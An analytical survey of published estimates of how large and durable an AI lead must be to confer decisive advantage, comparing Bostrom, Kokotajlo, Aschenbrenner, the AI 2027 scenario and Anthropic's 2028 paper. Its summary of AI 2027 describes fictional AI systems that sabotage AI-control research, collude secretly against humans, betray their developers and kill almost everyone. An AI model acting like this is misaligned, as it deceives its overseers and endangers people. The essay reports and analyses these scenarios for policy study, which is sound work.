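# How large and lasting an AI lead would have to be to be decisive: the published estimates, 2023 to 2026

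## What counts as a decisive lead, and how a lead is measured

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the distance between whoever has the most capable AI systems and whoever comes next. Strategists, AI companies and scenario writers often claim that a large enough lead would be decisive, meaning that its holder could settle who has power in the world, perhaps permanently. Between 2023 and 2026, many of them estimated how large that lead would have to be, and their estimates range from two months to several years. Some of this variation reflects disagreement about the technology, but much of it arises because people use "lead" and "decisive" to mean different things.

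Before any of these estimates appeared, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether one AI project might get so far ahead of all the others that it could dictate the future. The argument reached policy much later. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces its present prominence to two 2024 essays: *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Around the same time, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach advanced AI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

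### The technology in brief

Most of these arguments are about AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In many scenarios, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI systems taking over the work of improving AI.

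Bostrom writes the mechanism as *dI/dt = O/R*. The speed at which a system's intelligence (*I*) grows equals the effort going into improving it (*O*) divided by how strongly it resists improvement (*R*). While people supply the effort, *O* changes slowly. Once the system supplies most of it, *O* rises along with *I*, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. In one example, a system whose capability had been doubling every 18 months passes that point, doubles again in 7.5 months, and is a thousand times more capable within 18 months. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration, and it assumes that improvement gets steadily easier as the system gets better, which nobody knew to be true.

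A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run it. A follower who steals the weights can copy them in an afternoon and get the finished product without having to learn how to make it. Training a model and running it for millions of users takes enormous quantities of advanced chips, and chip factories take years to build. Model capability has risen with computing power for more than a decade, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, and developers need the same chips for the experiments that lead to better methods.

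### Three ways to state a lead

A lead usually means calendar time, measured as how long the follower needs to reach what the leader can do today. People also state leads as a difference in computing power or in research speed. The common unit for research speed is the research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, the leading company automates most of its research and reaches a multiplier of ten.

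The three measures can give very different impressions of the same two competitors. Suppose a company called South needs six months to match what its rival, North, can do today, which sounds close. North, however, owns a million advanced chips and South owns a hundred thousand. North's AI systems also triple the speed of its research, while South has no such help. In the six months South takes to reach North's present position, North makes eighteen months' worth of ordinary progress, so South ends up eighteen months behind.

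So "six months", "ten to one" and "three to one" were all accurate on the first day. The calculation assumes that South copies nothing and that North's multiplier stays at three, and both assumptions are contestable. Anthropic describes a similar real gap, with American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and the Chinese firm Huawei producing, by one analysis, 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

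Having a capable model is also different from deploying it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) tracks separate gaps in the quality of the technology, in how widely each economy has deployed it, and in hardware. In an essay of the same title, he writes that efficiency gains that let a follower match the leader's models do not necessarily close the deployment gap, and certainly do not close the infrastructure gap.

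### Size, durability, and whose lead it is

The size of a lead does not determine how long it lasts. By Bostrom's rough count, the United States built a fission bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union, a long lead by twentieth-century standards, but its monopoly ended when the Soviet Union built its own. China held a monopoly on silk production for more than two thousand years, and revealing the technique was punishable by death.

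If North and South do research at the same speed and nothing leaks, North's six-month lead is still six months a year later. The lead grows if North's research runs faster, and shrinks if South can copy. This copying is called diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology through publication, trade, imitation, staff moves or theft. Sytsma calls an initial, time-limited lead a first-mover advantage. He defines a decisive economic advantage as one where the gap keeps widening, so a large first-mover advantage is not decisive by size alone. An estimate that gives only a number of months omits whether the lead is growing or shrinking.

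It also matters whose lead is measured, because a company's lead can differ from its country's. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company has rivals three to nine months behind it and runs "twin arms races", one against China and one against its competitors at home. If the nearest domestic rival is three months behind and the best foreign company nine, the company has a three-month lead and the country a nine-month one. If the company then pauses for two months to test its systems while everyone else carries on at the same speed, its lead shrinks to one month and the country's to seven. If the pause lasts longer than three months, the domestic rival moves in front, and the country's lead stops shrinking at six months.

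A government could take over the leading project, and Bostrom thinks governments would probably try if they believed a breakthrough was close. He distinguishes the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the US government made the decisions.

The jump in productivity needed for a decisive lead also depends on how large a company or country is to begin with. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's book, includes a reply in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thinks is conceivable but unlikely. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, would need a far smaller one. Grace also cautions that an AI system could outperform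 all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if its copies work for thousands of customers with different aims.

### What "decisive" can mean

In the mildest sense, a lead is decisive if it secures favourable terms for the leader. Anthropic wants democracies to be far enough ahead to set the rules and norms for AI and to negotiate with authoritarian states from strength. The company describes a continuing contest and rejects the idea of a finish line at which one side wins. A lead can be decisive in this sense while the rival remains a great power with its own AI industry and army.

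Economic dominance is a stronger claim. Sytsma defines decisive economic advantage as a regime in which an economic lead keeps widening until the follower no longer has the means to catch up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of global output without having to attack anyone or break any international norm. The essay is openly speculative, and its author accepts the conclusion only if the leader makes a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

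Military dominance, or decisive military advantage, is the ability to defeat any rival, including its nuclear forces, with acceptable losses. Aschenbrenner means this when he writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". The standard is very demanding because it includes nuclear forces, so a country that would win a war but lose several cities does not meet it. Mateusz describes advantages that fall short of it, from a better bargaining position to near-certain victory in a war with heavy losses, and also points out that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose its will on them.

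The highest standard for a decisive lead is permanent control. Bostrom's term for this is decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [the leading project] to achieve complete world domination". The advantage required depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

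Having such an advantage is also different from using it. Bostrom calls the result of using it a singleton, a world order with a single global decision-making agency, which could be a tyranny, a democracy, or even a set of global norms with effective enforcement. His example of restraint is the United States between 1945 and 1949, which may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to build one. Some prominent people, including John von Neumann, favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The US government instead offered in 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin refused and an arms race followed. Bostrom thinks the human and political damage from conquest largely explains why a state might hold back, and that this damage would lessen as the technological gap grew.

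Both writers and their critics switch between these meanings. Mateusz treats Amodei's "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage" as equivalent to Bostrom's world domination. That seems about right for Aschenbrenner, who expects an advantage that holds even against nuclear deterrents. The comparison fits Anthropic's 2026 paper badly, although Amodei himself has written of turning a temporary lead into a "durable advantage", which is more than favourable terms. An estimate of twelve months for the mild meaning does not contradict an estimate of five years for the strong one.

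### Fast and slow transitions

In his central argument, Bostrom compares how long the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence takes with the time gap between competitors when it starts. For the gap, he looks at six technologies that mattered to both superpowers in the Cold War. The superpowers' gap ranged from about one month, for putting a person into space, to about 60 months, for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads.

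If the transition takes hours, days or weeks, gaps of that size mean the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one begins, leaving a single leader. If it takes many years or decades, several projects go through it at the same time, and none is likely to be far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest.

In between, it could go either way. In his worked example, the transition takes one year, and the leader enters it six months before the follower. The first nine months are slow and the last three very fast, because the AI itself begins to contribute most of the improvement only at month nine. When the leader reaches strong superintelligence at month twelve, the follower is at its own month six, still three months short of the point where progress speeds up. The lead in time stays at six months, but the gap in capability widens once the leader's progress speeds up, so the two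 can be far apart even though both are in the transition at the same time.

The arithmetic is sound, but it rests on only six historical cases, nearly all of them large state programmes to build hardware. Bostrom says that software would be a closer analogy, but that lags in software are hard to measure because competing products are released in stages and do different things. Kokotajlo argued in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that a single leader might emerge from gradual progress as well as from a fast transition. He acknowledged that the Industrial Revolution is an awkward precedent, since it concentrated enormous power in a few nations, never just one, and they kept each other in check.

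### The main positions

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's view that with a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Anthropic aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it expects to put democracies in a commanding position. Other writers value a lead mainly because it gives the leader time to make its systems safe without being overtaken. Mateusz doubts that a decisive advantage is achievable in practice and warns that racing for one could leave both sides worse off.

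## The view that a lead of months could be enough

People who think a short lead could be decisive mostly rely on one calculation. They take a technological gap, in years, that let one side decisively defeat another in the past, estimate how many times faster technology will advance once AI does the research, and divide the gap by that number. A gap of 30 years becomes three years if progress runs ten times faster, and less than four months if it runs a hundred times faster.

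Kokotajlo wrote out this calculation in 2019. Aschenbrenner's June 2024 figures fit it, although he does not state it. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a two-month lead through a detailed story. For the calculation to hold, the historical gap must have been enough, progress must speed up as much as assumed, and the leader must still be ahead when that happens. Kokotajlo later concluded that he had been wrong about how easily a lead lasts.

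### Thirty years in the industrial era

In his 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo answered people who thought that gradual progress ruled out a single winner. He accepted their picture of the future, which came from Paul Christiano and resembled the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that even then there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world. He worried that an AI system with its own aims might do so, but did not expect a group of people to. He hoped that a project with a trustworthy system would hold back and perhaps help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

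To estimate how large a lead this would take, he imagines sending a country back in time to fight the whole world of 30 years earlier. He borrows the Elo rating from chess, in which a player who is 400 points ahead wins about 90% of games. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He also notes that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks one ship of a new type could typically have beaten a whole fleet of the old. Small, advanced nations also regularly defeated much larger empires during the colonial period.

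Kokotajlo concludes that on several occasions in the past 300 years, a state with a 30-year lead over everyone else could have conquered the world. No state ever had such a lead. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, he reasons, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should give the same advantage.

Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and one reader disputed his German example. The reader argued that the German army of 1939 depended on trade and supplies that did not exist in 1910, so its tanks would have advanced only until they ran out of fuel. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have seized western Europe's industry and rebuilt its economy around that industry within a year or two. The reader replied that the industry of 1910 was too primitive to keep such an army running. The reader also cited Afghanistan, where the United States attacked an opponent whose serious weapons came from a war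 that ended in 1989. That gap was close to the one Kokotajlo had in mind, and the war still ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but was unsure what it implied for AI.

These objections make the 30-year figure less certain but don't provide a better one. They also show that a technological lead depends on the economy behind it, so a leader in AI would have to protect its supply of chips and electricity as well as its ideas.

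### Keeping ideas secret

Kokotajlo argues that a single project could win without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. This answers a common objection to scenarios with a single winner, which is that no project can invent that much. In his model, each project produces ideas at its own rate and decides which of them to publish. A project that publishes nothing can use its own secrets plus everything the rest of the world has published, so it can be ahead of everyone while producing only a small share of the world's ideas.

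This argument holds only if the leading project can keep its secrets. Kokotajlo assumes that when AI progress speeds up 10 to 100 times, leaks and successful spying increase only a little, because they still depend on people and institutions much like today's. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project does.

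A secretive project also needs funding. Kokotajlo thought that investors, a parent company or a government could support one for about five years, since DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year. Christiano disagreed, arguing that a project that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on more computing power and other people's inventions, so one that refuses to sell should fall behind. The problem gets worse in a very fast-growing economy, because investors who are rich this year may be poor by the standards of the next funding round.

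Other readers suggested that a company could avoid this problem by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google earns money from search without publishing its methods. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the growing economy and spend the revenue on a secret project. A tax seems a good solution for a state, but it does little for a private company acting alone.

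The followers could also pool their research and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo expects this to be hard, because he thinks AI progress depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would count as a project with a decisive advantage. Here he partly concedes the objection, since a coalition that included most of the world would look very little like a single winner.

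In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and the front-runner begins a year ahead. Spying, leaks and sales then cut its lead to six months. He counts those six months as 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But his own speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years, and six months would be worth 30 years only if progress ran at least 60 times faster. The table shows how many years of ordinary progress various leads are worth.

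| Lead | Progress 10 times faster | 25 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 17 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 12.5 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 25 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 75 years | 300 years |

### Why a speed-up can shrink the lead

Kokotajlo himself identified a more serious problem in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He wrote that he had confused the number of secret ideas a leader holds with the time a follower would need to discover them. When everyone finds ideas faster, a follower needs less time to discover the same number of secrets.

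Suppose North is three years ahead of South at ordinary speed but would need to be 30 years ahead. If public research then makes both of them ten times faster, the lead North needs falls to three years. But South can now rediscover North's secrets in 0.3 years, so North still has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

If each company speeds up through its own secret work, the leader's lead in time does not shrink. Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. In the same way, North would stay three years ahead, which would be enough once the lead it needed fell to three years. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in seconds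 shrinks a great deal.

He concluded that his original argument was wrong. If the leader produces only a small part of overall progress, keeping a three-year lead through the whole transition is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. He still guessed that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years.

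He did not withdraw the estimate that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for anyone who kept it. When a reader asked whether the advantage should depend on ideas instead of time, he agreed this might be a better approach and said his own range was a rough guess.

Kokotajlo took his 30 years from the histories of great powers. One reader argued that a project spending a billion dollars a year, about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, would need a much larger lead than a great power would. Kokotajlo cited Hernán Cortés in reply, who landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and ruled it three years later. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can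 Still Lead to DSA* that he was imagining a company gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism, without fighting it.

After the correction, a short lead is likely to be decisive only if much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. A company might do this by using its best AI system for its own research and keeping that system from everyone else.

### The Gulf War and a compressed century

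Aschenbrenner's historical example of a decisive technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and at least 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

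He writes that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's 20 to 30 year lead in the Gulf War. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a speed-up of somewhat more than ten times. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. A one-year lead would equal little more than ten years, so it would be decisive only if progress were faster or a smaller gap than the coalition's were enough.

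The analogy also leaves out production. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained its soldiers to use them, while a country with a new superintelligence would have to do both before its rival caught up. Aschenbrenner expects robots to take over factory work, economic growth to reach tens of percent a year, and the leader to build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. If the factories arrive later than the designs, the leader would need a longer lead. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner extends his claim to countries that have them because he expects that new sensors, drones and missile defences could disarm those countries.

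He gives his shortest figure, "mere months", only for a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months might separate AI roughly as capable as people from AI far more capable. Faster military progress alone would not justify this figure. At ten times normal speed, three months yield two and a half years of progress, which is too little to win a war like the one in Iraq. But the first superintelligences might be decisive before anyone had built new armed forces. His examples are hacking that shuts down a rival's military, small swarms of drones that threaten the rival's leaders, and new biological weapons.

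Aschenbrenner is cautious here, calling it "plausible" that months could be decisive and saying that the first systems would "perhaps" be enough. A reader who expects a transition lasting several years, or who doubts that hacking alone could disable a large military, can accept his Gulf War comparison but reject the estimate of months.

He also doesn't assume that the United States will have such a lead. He expects Western companies to have an algorithmic advantage equivalent to ten or even a hundred times more computing power, but thinks China could easily steal the algorithms because the companies' security is so weak. China could also steal the weights of an AI system able to do AI research, start its own intelligence explosion, and overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. He thinks China can make good enough chips, and notes that over the previous decade it built about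 as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He wants much stricter security and, eventually, a government project because he thinks the lead could disappear.

### Two months in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that speeds up mostly because it uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. In early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. They improve three times as fast by January 2027 and 25 times as fast by that August. These multipliers apply only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which AI systems cannot speed up nearly as much.

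OpenBrain's main foreign rival is DeepCent, a Chinese company that is six months behind in the middle of 2026. China then pools the work of its AI companies, and in February 2027 it steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best system at the time. A spy continues to pass on OpenBrain's methods. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind, but its multiplier is 10 while OpenBrain's is 25, mainly because DeepCent has about half as much computing power. China has also lost its last spy, and the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports.

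With these multipliers, the lead should grow quickly. DeepCent, working at ten times normal speed, needs two months to do the 20 months of ordinary research that separate it from OpenBrain's current position. In those two months, OpenBrain does another 50 months' worth, which would take DeepCent five months to match. The story puts DeepCent only three months behind in November if OpenBrain keeps going, which would make sense if DeepCent's multiplier also rises.

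Fifty months is a little over four years, far less than the 20 to 30 years in Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's historical comparisons. Two months would equal 30 years only with a multiplier of 180. OpenBrain reaches 200 in one of the story's two endings, in February 2028, but that figure measures the speed of AI research. Weapons and factories also require materials, construction and physical testing, and in the story they don't advance 200 times faster.

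According to an appendix, however, if ordinary research would reach a method's limits in five to ten years, research running 100 times faster would reach them in about 18 to 37 days. The leader would then have to find a new approach, and a follower two months behind could reach the same limits before the leader found one. A very high multiplier therefore makes a two-month lead more valuable only while much remains to be discovered.

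The two-month lead matters most in September, when OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Agent-4 appears to be sabotaging research into controlling AI systems. The team wants to go back to the less capable Agent-3 while they investigate. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. They fear that if OpenBrain alone pauses, China could take the lead and, with it, control over the future.

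In October, someone leaks the safety team's memo to the press, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to pause. By then, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so stopping for two months would mean giving up more than eight years' worth. The committee could gain more time by attacking Chinese data centres or by quickly negotiating a treaty, but its members consider both extreme and unlikely.

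Nobody in the story shows that a two-month Chinese lead would be decisive. In August, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead might leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and they treat this as one frightening possibility among several. In October, the committee weighs a known risk from Agent-4 against a defeat that nobody has worked out in detail. The story seems realistic about how a short lead could push people into taking risks, but it is poor evidence that a two-month lead would decide who controls the world.

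### What happens to the lead in the two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. By November 2027, OpenBrain has a much more capable successor, Agent-5, and DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while they are winning, and the President agrees.

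The United States never uses its three-month lead to defeat China. By early 2028, DeepCent also has a system somewhat more capable than people, and it and the American system secretly agree to help each other against humans. Both countries build huge numbers of robots and new weapons. In 2029 they make peace and replace their AI systems with a shared one, supposedly designed to serve both populations. It instead serves the aims of the two older systems, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone.

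In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to reassess. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December 2027, the American lead is gone, and OpenBrain and DeepCent have systems of similar ability.

OpenBrain then pulls ahead again because the government has given it other American companies' computing power, leaving it with half of the world's AI computing power, five times as much as DeepCent. In February 2028 its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. Superintelligence arrives in April. In July, DeepCent's misaligned system secretly offers to betray China, and the resulting deal gives OpenBrain's system most of the resources of space because the United States is stronger. By about 2030,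 an AI-assisted coup has brought down the Chinese government, and the United States effectively controls a new world government.

The United States therefore ends up dominant in the branch where it gives up its entire two-month lead. Its fivefold lead in computing power lasts longer, and it also benefits from a treacherous Chinese AI system. If DeepCent had solved the same safety problem, or had controlled as many chips as OpenBrain, losing the two months could have hurt the United States much more.

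Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not recommend the slowdown ending. They prefer slowing down to racing, but reject many of the other choices in both branches. They also consider the ending optimistic about how easily researchers could make its AI systems safe. It is their best guess at how people might stay in control by muddling through, with a lot of luck and with decent people winning the power struggles.

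In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task during 2027. The co-authors think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. A two-month lead would cover a sixth of a one-year transition, a thirtieth of a five-year one, and most of one that took ten or eleven weeks.

### Why China stays three to six months behind

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. *Why America Wins*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group behind the scenario, gives computing power as the main reason for the American lead. The group estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI and China had about 15%. It expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even if China continues to smuggle in chips and makes more of its own.

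A fivefold national advantage produces such a short lead because no company has all of its country's chips. Google, the best supplied, has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, while OpenAI has 5 to 10% and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China concentrates chips in a single project with about 10% of the world's total. American companies keep competing, and the largest has 15 to 20%. The leading American project is then only one and a half to two times as large as the Chinese one.

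Algorithms also spread easily. Companies learn about each other's methods by reading published papers, testing each other's models and hiring each other's researchers. According to the reply, this is why all the big companies are within about a year of one another. Tighter security would help a leader, but very strict rules would also drive researchers away.

If the same model is right, having two to four times as many human researchers would not make up for China's shortage of chips. In the model, even a thousandfold increase in the research workforce, with every new AI researcher as good as the best human one, makes algorithmic progress only 25 times faster, because researchers have to share the chips on which they test their ideas.

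AI Futures Project describes a Chinese lag of three to six months through 2028, which does not quite match its AI 2027 scenario. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027, and level with it in December of the slowdown ending. The range is more accurate for the usual gap than for the gap at moments when it affects a decision.

Kokotajlo's 2019 assumption that a leading project could keep its secrets is also hard to reconcile with easily copied algorithms. The later *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, includes a Chinese spy at OpenBrain and the successful theft of its weights. He has since told Rodriguez in a podcast interview that security experts at major AI companies believe China has probably penetrated those companies already. In the story, OpenBrain keeps its lead because China can steal methods, and once a finished system, but cannot steal enough chips to use them as well.

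The lead is also temporary. Chinese companies depend on foreign manufacturers for their best chips, and AI Futures Project expects them to make significant numbers of their own by the early 2030s if the United States continues to enforce its export controls poorly. Strict enforcement could delay this until the late 2030s. With weak enforcement, the group expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030, but with strict enforcement it expects a strong lead that lasts until 2035 or later.

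### What the *AI 2027* team has said since

The date of the intelligence explosion therefore matters as much as the size of the lead, and AI Futures Project has changed its forecast of that date more than once. It published three updates between December 2025 and August 2026, and said when introducing the April one that it revises its forecasts in both directions.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, a scenario that it does recommend, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the writing to *AI 2040*, calls a joint regulatory system with China the linchpin of the plan in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A*. The American government in *AI 2040* faces much the same problem as OpenBrain's committee, with analysts warning that China will carry on if the United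 States slows down alone.

Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, about two years later than in *AI 2027*. The reasoning in *Why America Wins* implies that the delay would help China. If the United States continued to enforce its chip controls poorly, it could enter the intelligence explosion with almost no lead. If the explosion came in 2027 or 2028, China would still be short of chips, and a US lead of a few months would be much more likely.

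## The view that one to two years would give a commanding position

Anthropic wants a longer lead than OpenBrain has in *AI 2027*, but expects it to achieve less. In its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028, and that this would put them in a position to set the rules for AI while China was still competing.

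### What the longer lead would buy

American systems are now at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, by estimates that Anthropic calls uncertain. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, a major advance in a 2028 American model would not reach China until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic's example of such an advance is Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. With a lead of a year or two, a country could repair its own software before its rival had such a model.

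In the first of the two scenarios, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and the American lead is still growing. Businesses around the world run on American AI, and Chinese AI firms sell almost exclusively to a small group of autocracies. The United States has better cyber defences, a strong deterrent, and more leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance.

In the second scenario, the United States has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China adopts them faster than the United States adopts its own in the economy, armed forces and hacking operations. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across poorer countries, offering cheap, second-tier models on older Chinese chips. China can spare those chips because it uses American ones at home. Power shifts towards China even though the United States still has better models.

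Anthropic treats a lead of a few months as almost no lead, whereas Aschenbrenner thought months might be decisive. The company considers model intelligence the most important part of the competition, but thinks a country with slightly worse AI could still come out ahead by adopting it faster and selling it more widely, so the American lead has to be long enough to outweigh those advantages. Anthropic does not explain why 12 months would be enough and 8 would not.

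### From chips to a durable lead

Anthropic expects the longer lead to come from computing power. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. As AI systems do more of the research, the best models also help build their successors. Anthropic writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead.

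Huawei produces very little computing power compared with Nvidia, and an analysis cited by Anthropic projects that Huawei's output will fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. Another study estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.

Anthropic does not show how an elevenfold advantage becomes 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the computing power needed for a given level of ability about fourfold each year. At that rate, a follower with equally good methods but an eleventh of the leader's computing power would need about 21 months to match what the leader can do today, or about 14 months if the follower's computing power also doubled every year.

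| Leader's advantage in computing power | Lead if methods improve fourfold a year | Lead if the follower's computing power also doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2 times (leading American project against a single Chinese one, AI Futures Project) | 3.5 to 6 months | 2 to 4 months |
| 2 to 3 times (large American company against DeepSeek in early 2025, Amodei) | 6 to 9.5 months | 4 to 6 months |
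| 11 times (the United States against China under tighter controls, Anthropic) | 21 months | 14 months |

Amodei thought DeepSeek's model was close to American models seven to ten months older, which roughly fits the table. This is only one case, and both figures are his. Still, the calculation suggests why Anthropic's target is much longer than the three to six months AI Futures Project expects. Anthropic compares whole countries, while AI Futures Project compares the leading project in each.

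The calculation also shows a weakness in the target. If AI made methods improve sixteenfold a year for both sides, the 21-month lead would shrink to about ten months. To keep the full lead through such a speed-up, the American companies would have to improve their methods faster than China did. Kokotajlo corrected himself on a similar point in 2021.

### Closing the gaps

Chinese companies have so few chips that they should be further behind than they are. Anthropic credits their talent but says they stay close by evading chip controls and copying American models. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls don't prevent this because they cover the sale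 of chips but not their use from abroad.

The copying works through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

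Anthropic wants the US government to spend more on catching smugglers, stop Chinese companies from using controlled chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The House passed a bill on foreign data centres by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its paper. The company also wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and American developers to share information about them with each other and the government. It asks the government to promote American chips and models abroad before cheaper Chinese systems become established there.

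Tighter chip controls would also make copying harder, since a company needs a fair amount of computing power to distil a model well.

### A contest without a finish line

Anthropic expects a continuing contest and warns that the word "race", which it also uses, can falsely suggest a finish line. In its first scenario, however, the lead reinforces itself. Other countries prefer to work with the leader, which enlarges the market for American AI and the group of countries writing the rules. Skilled researchers also move to where companies are building the best systems.

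These two claims are compatible if China could still break the cycle, for example by learning to make advanced chips in large numbers. But if the American lead in chips, research and customers kept growing, it would eventually resemble Sytsma's decisive economic advantage, in which the follower loses the means to catch up. Anthropic's scenarios stop in 2028, before anyone could tell which was happening. The company clearly hopes for a lasting advantage, since it writes of a chance to "lock in" the lead.

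### From chip generations to a lasting advantage

The US government once had a rough idea of how large a technological lead was enough. Under its old "sliding scale", it tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies, so a rival's products could improve as long as American ones did too. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described this policy in September 2022 when he announced that the government was abandoning it (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

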